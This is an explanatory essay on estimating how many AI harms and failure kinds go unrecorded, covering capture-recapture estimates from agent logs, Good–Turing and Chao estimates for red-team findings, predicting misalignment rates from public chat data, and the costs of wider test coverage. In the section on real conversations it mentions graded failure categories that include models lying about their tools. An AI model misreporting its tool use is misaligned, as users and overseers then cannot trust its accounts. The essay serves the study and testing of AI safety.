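*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method against a known total. Software replayed the recorded actions of AI agents while several logs collected records of them, and a separate ledger counted every action. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the programs that carried two of the logs simultaneously, so those logs lost many of the same records. Estimates from those two logs were too low by an average of 54 actions, about a sixth of the total, and the 95 percent interval contained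 the true count in only 10 of 277 runs.

The two lists need to miss things for different reasons. With the addition of a different kind of evidence, a record of what the actions had changed by the end, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Even if all 23 runs that Theodoro discarded count as failures, the rate is about 90 percent.

For AI harm, hospital records of poisonings might serve as a second list, because they don't depend on journalists. But someone would have to match patients to news stories. If the matcher missed 20 of the 100 shared incidents in the example, the estimate would rise from 400 to 500. In one of Theodoro's earlier simulations, matching records by description instead of exact identifiers cut the share of intervals containing the true count from 95 to 40 percent.

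The same problem arises in aviation, which has much better records than AI. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, combined accident records from 128 sources but declined to estimate how many accidents were missing from all of them. The worldwide lists that could have provided an independent check were already among those sources.

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. The closest uses are for test findings, and Theodoro cites two. One project estimated how complete an AI-run security audit was by treating each auditing method as a separate list. Another estimated the number of labelling errors, but its ranges were too wide to improve on a simple count.

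Two other estimates need only one list, provided that it shows how often each kind of problem came up. Imagine that a red team logs 200 failures and sorts them into 30 kinds, of which 12 occurred once and six occurred twice. The *Good–Turing* estimate is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of observations, f₁/n. Here it is 12/200, so there is roughly a 6 percent chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The *Chao* estimate gives the number of kinds, including those nobody has seen:

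kinds seen + f₁²/(2f₂) = 30 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 42

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If many kinds have turned up only once and few have turned up twice, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. *STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to software testing, treats Chao's formula as a lower bound, so the red team has probably missed at least 12 kinds.

Researchers already use the two measures to decide when a list of categories is complete enough. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026), which classifies software flaws, required an unseen share below 5 percent and less than one missing category, and the imaginary red team meets neither requirement.

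The Good–Turing figure is imprecise for small samples. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how much language models know beyond what tests reveal, describes the figure's variance as extremely high and uses a smoothed version. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95 percent confidence, the error is within about 36 percentage points for 200 observations and 5 points for 10,000. Actual errors are usually smaller, but a figure of 6 percent from 200 failures is still a rough guide.

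Both estimates also cover only what the same search would find if it continued. If a red team sends only hacking prompts, it may stop finding new kinds of failure after a month. Its Good–Turing estimate will then approach zero, even though the team hasn't tested how the model answers questions about medication.

### Testing on real conversations

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by drawing test prompts at random from real use. Each kind of request then appears about as often as it does in real use, so the results need no weighting, and no kind is excluded in advance. Outsiders usually can't do this because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether a public collection of conversations could replace the private data.

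Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a set of a million conversations that volunteers agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They took about 100,000 at random, removed the last reply from each and had five newer OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new one. Another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, including self-harm, emotional reliance and lying about tools. They then compared the resulting failure rates with estimates from at least 200,000 private conversations per model.

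The public data gave a fair idea of which failures were common and which were rare. Predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95 percent were within a factor of 11. A predicted rate of one in 10,000 could easily be one in 3,000 or one in 36,000. These predictions are crude, but the true rates varied about ten-thousandfold between failures. The method even detected GPT-5.1's learned habit of using web search as a calculator. Without access to the models' private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, the average error rose only to a factor of 4.0.

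The method worked much less well for agents. In six categories linked to longer tasks with tools, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few huge errors must account for much of that figure, because these categories make up almost a third of the total and only 5 percent of all predictions were off by more than a factor of 11. Still, the weakness makes sense, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and WildChat predates most agents.

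Random sampling picks up requests that a hand-picked test set would leave out, but grading can still miss harms that don't fit its categories. The 19 categories have no separate category for unsafe medical advice, so a dangerous answer about a dose would count only if it also fitted another one, such as fabricated facts. People who agree to publish their chats may also avoid sensitive subjects. A sample of 100,000 conversations can easily miss a failure that occurs once in a million, so developers still need targeted tests for rare catastrophes.

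### Finding categories that nobody listed

In another part of the study, Sheahan and Carroll gave the grading model no list. It read replies from 15 models made by four companies and described anything it classified as misaligned. They used these descriptions to rank the models, but an auditor could also read them for harms that don't fit any existing category.

Victims are another source. A survey could ask respondents to describe in their own words any harm an AI system has done to them or someone they know. It would need to give cues first, such as health advice, money, a partner and pictures, because an open question isn't enough by itself. The old US crime survey had an open question about attacks "in some other way", but the redesigned questions of 1992 still turned up many more assaults.

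Outside evaluators may notice what a developer's staff don't. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook how people and organisations will use it. They want lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field to work alongside engineers, starting before anyone builds the system. They also report that most AI experts fail to consider insiders, who, like the known perpetrator, already have access. Their case rests on experience in computer security, not on an experiment. A developer could test it by giving a mixed team and a technical team the same model and comparing the kinds of failure each finds.

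Yu and colleagues suggest flaw-reporting portals where anyone can submit failures. The benchmark's maintainers would check the submissions, add them to a numbered new version and credit the finders. Such a portal should count duplicate reports before merging them, because the Good–Turing and Chao estimates depend on how many problems were reported only once or twice. Its form should also ask whether the victim was the user and whether the victim knew the person responsible. Answers to these questions would have made the incident databases far more informative.

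Legal reporting duties won't fill the gap soon. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the laws in California and, from 2027, New York apply to a handful of developers, cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require reports to be published. The EU's rules are broader but don't require authorities to pool or publish the reports they receive.

Once a developer has added new categories, it should run the old and new suites side by side for at least one release, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics did with its questionnaires. This is easier with AI than with people because the Bureau had to split its sample, while a developer can run both suites on the same model. Any difference in the results then comes from the suites and the randomness of the replies. Without the overlap, readers can't tell whether a new score reflects a safer model or easier questions.

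### What wider coverage costs

Adding categories without adding prompts leaves fewer prompts for each category. With 2,100 prompts in one category and no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.14 percent. If the same prompts are spread evenly over MIT's 24 subdomains, each gets about 87, and the limit rises to 3.4 percent. More categories also mean more false alarms. If each category has a 5 percent chance of looking worse than last year by luck alone, there is a 71 percent chance that at least one of the 24 will. A developer can reduce both problems by putting more prompts in categories with high weights and uncertain failure rates, and by testing minor categories in rotation.

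The extra tests also need maintenance. Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale. Translation adds to the work. 165 of the benchmarks are in English only, and a suite that tests a category only in English may miss failures like those Gaikwad found in Yoruba.

With a long list of categories, a developer could also write one prompt for each and report full coverage. Even ten prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. The auditor can prevent this by deciding in advance how precise a result must be for a category to count as tested. If the standard is to rule out failure rates above 1 percent, each category needs about 300 prompts without a failure.

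The last objection is that a published list of gaps might show attackers where to look. This is a reasonable worry for weapons and hacking, but an untested category isn't necessarily a weak one, and attackers can probe a public model themselves. Developers can name the category and keep the details private. MLCommons similarly publishes 12,000 prompts in each language for practice and keeps another 12,000 secret for the official test. Where a gap could help someone cause mass harm, the developer could disclose it only to a regulator or an outside auditor. The objection has little force for wrong doses and emotional dependence, since there is usually no attacker to tip off and users could protect themselves better if they knew nobody had tested for the harm.
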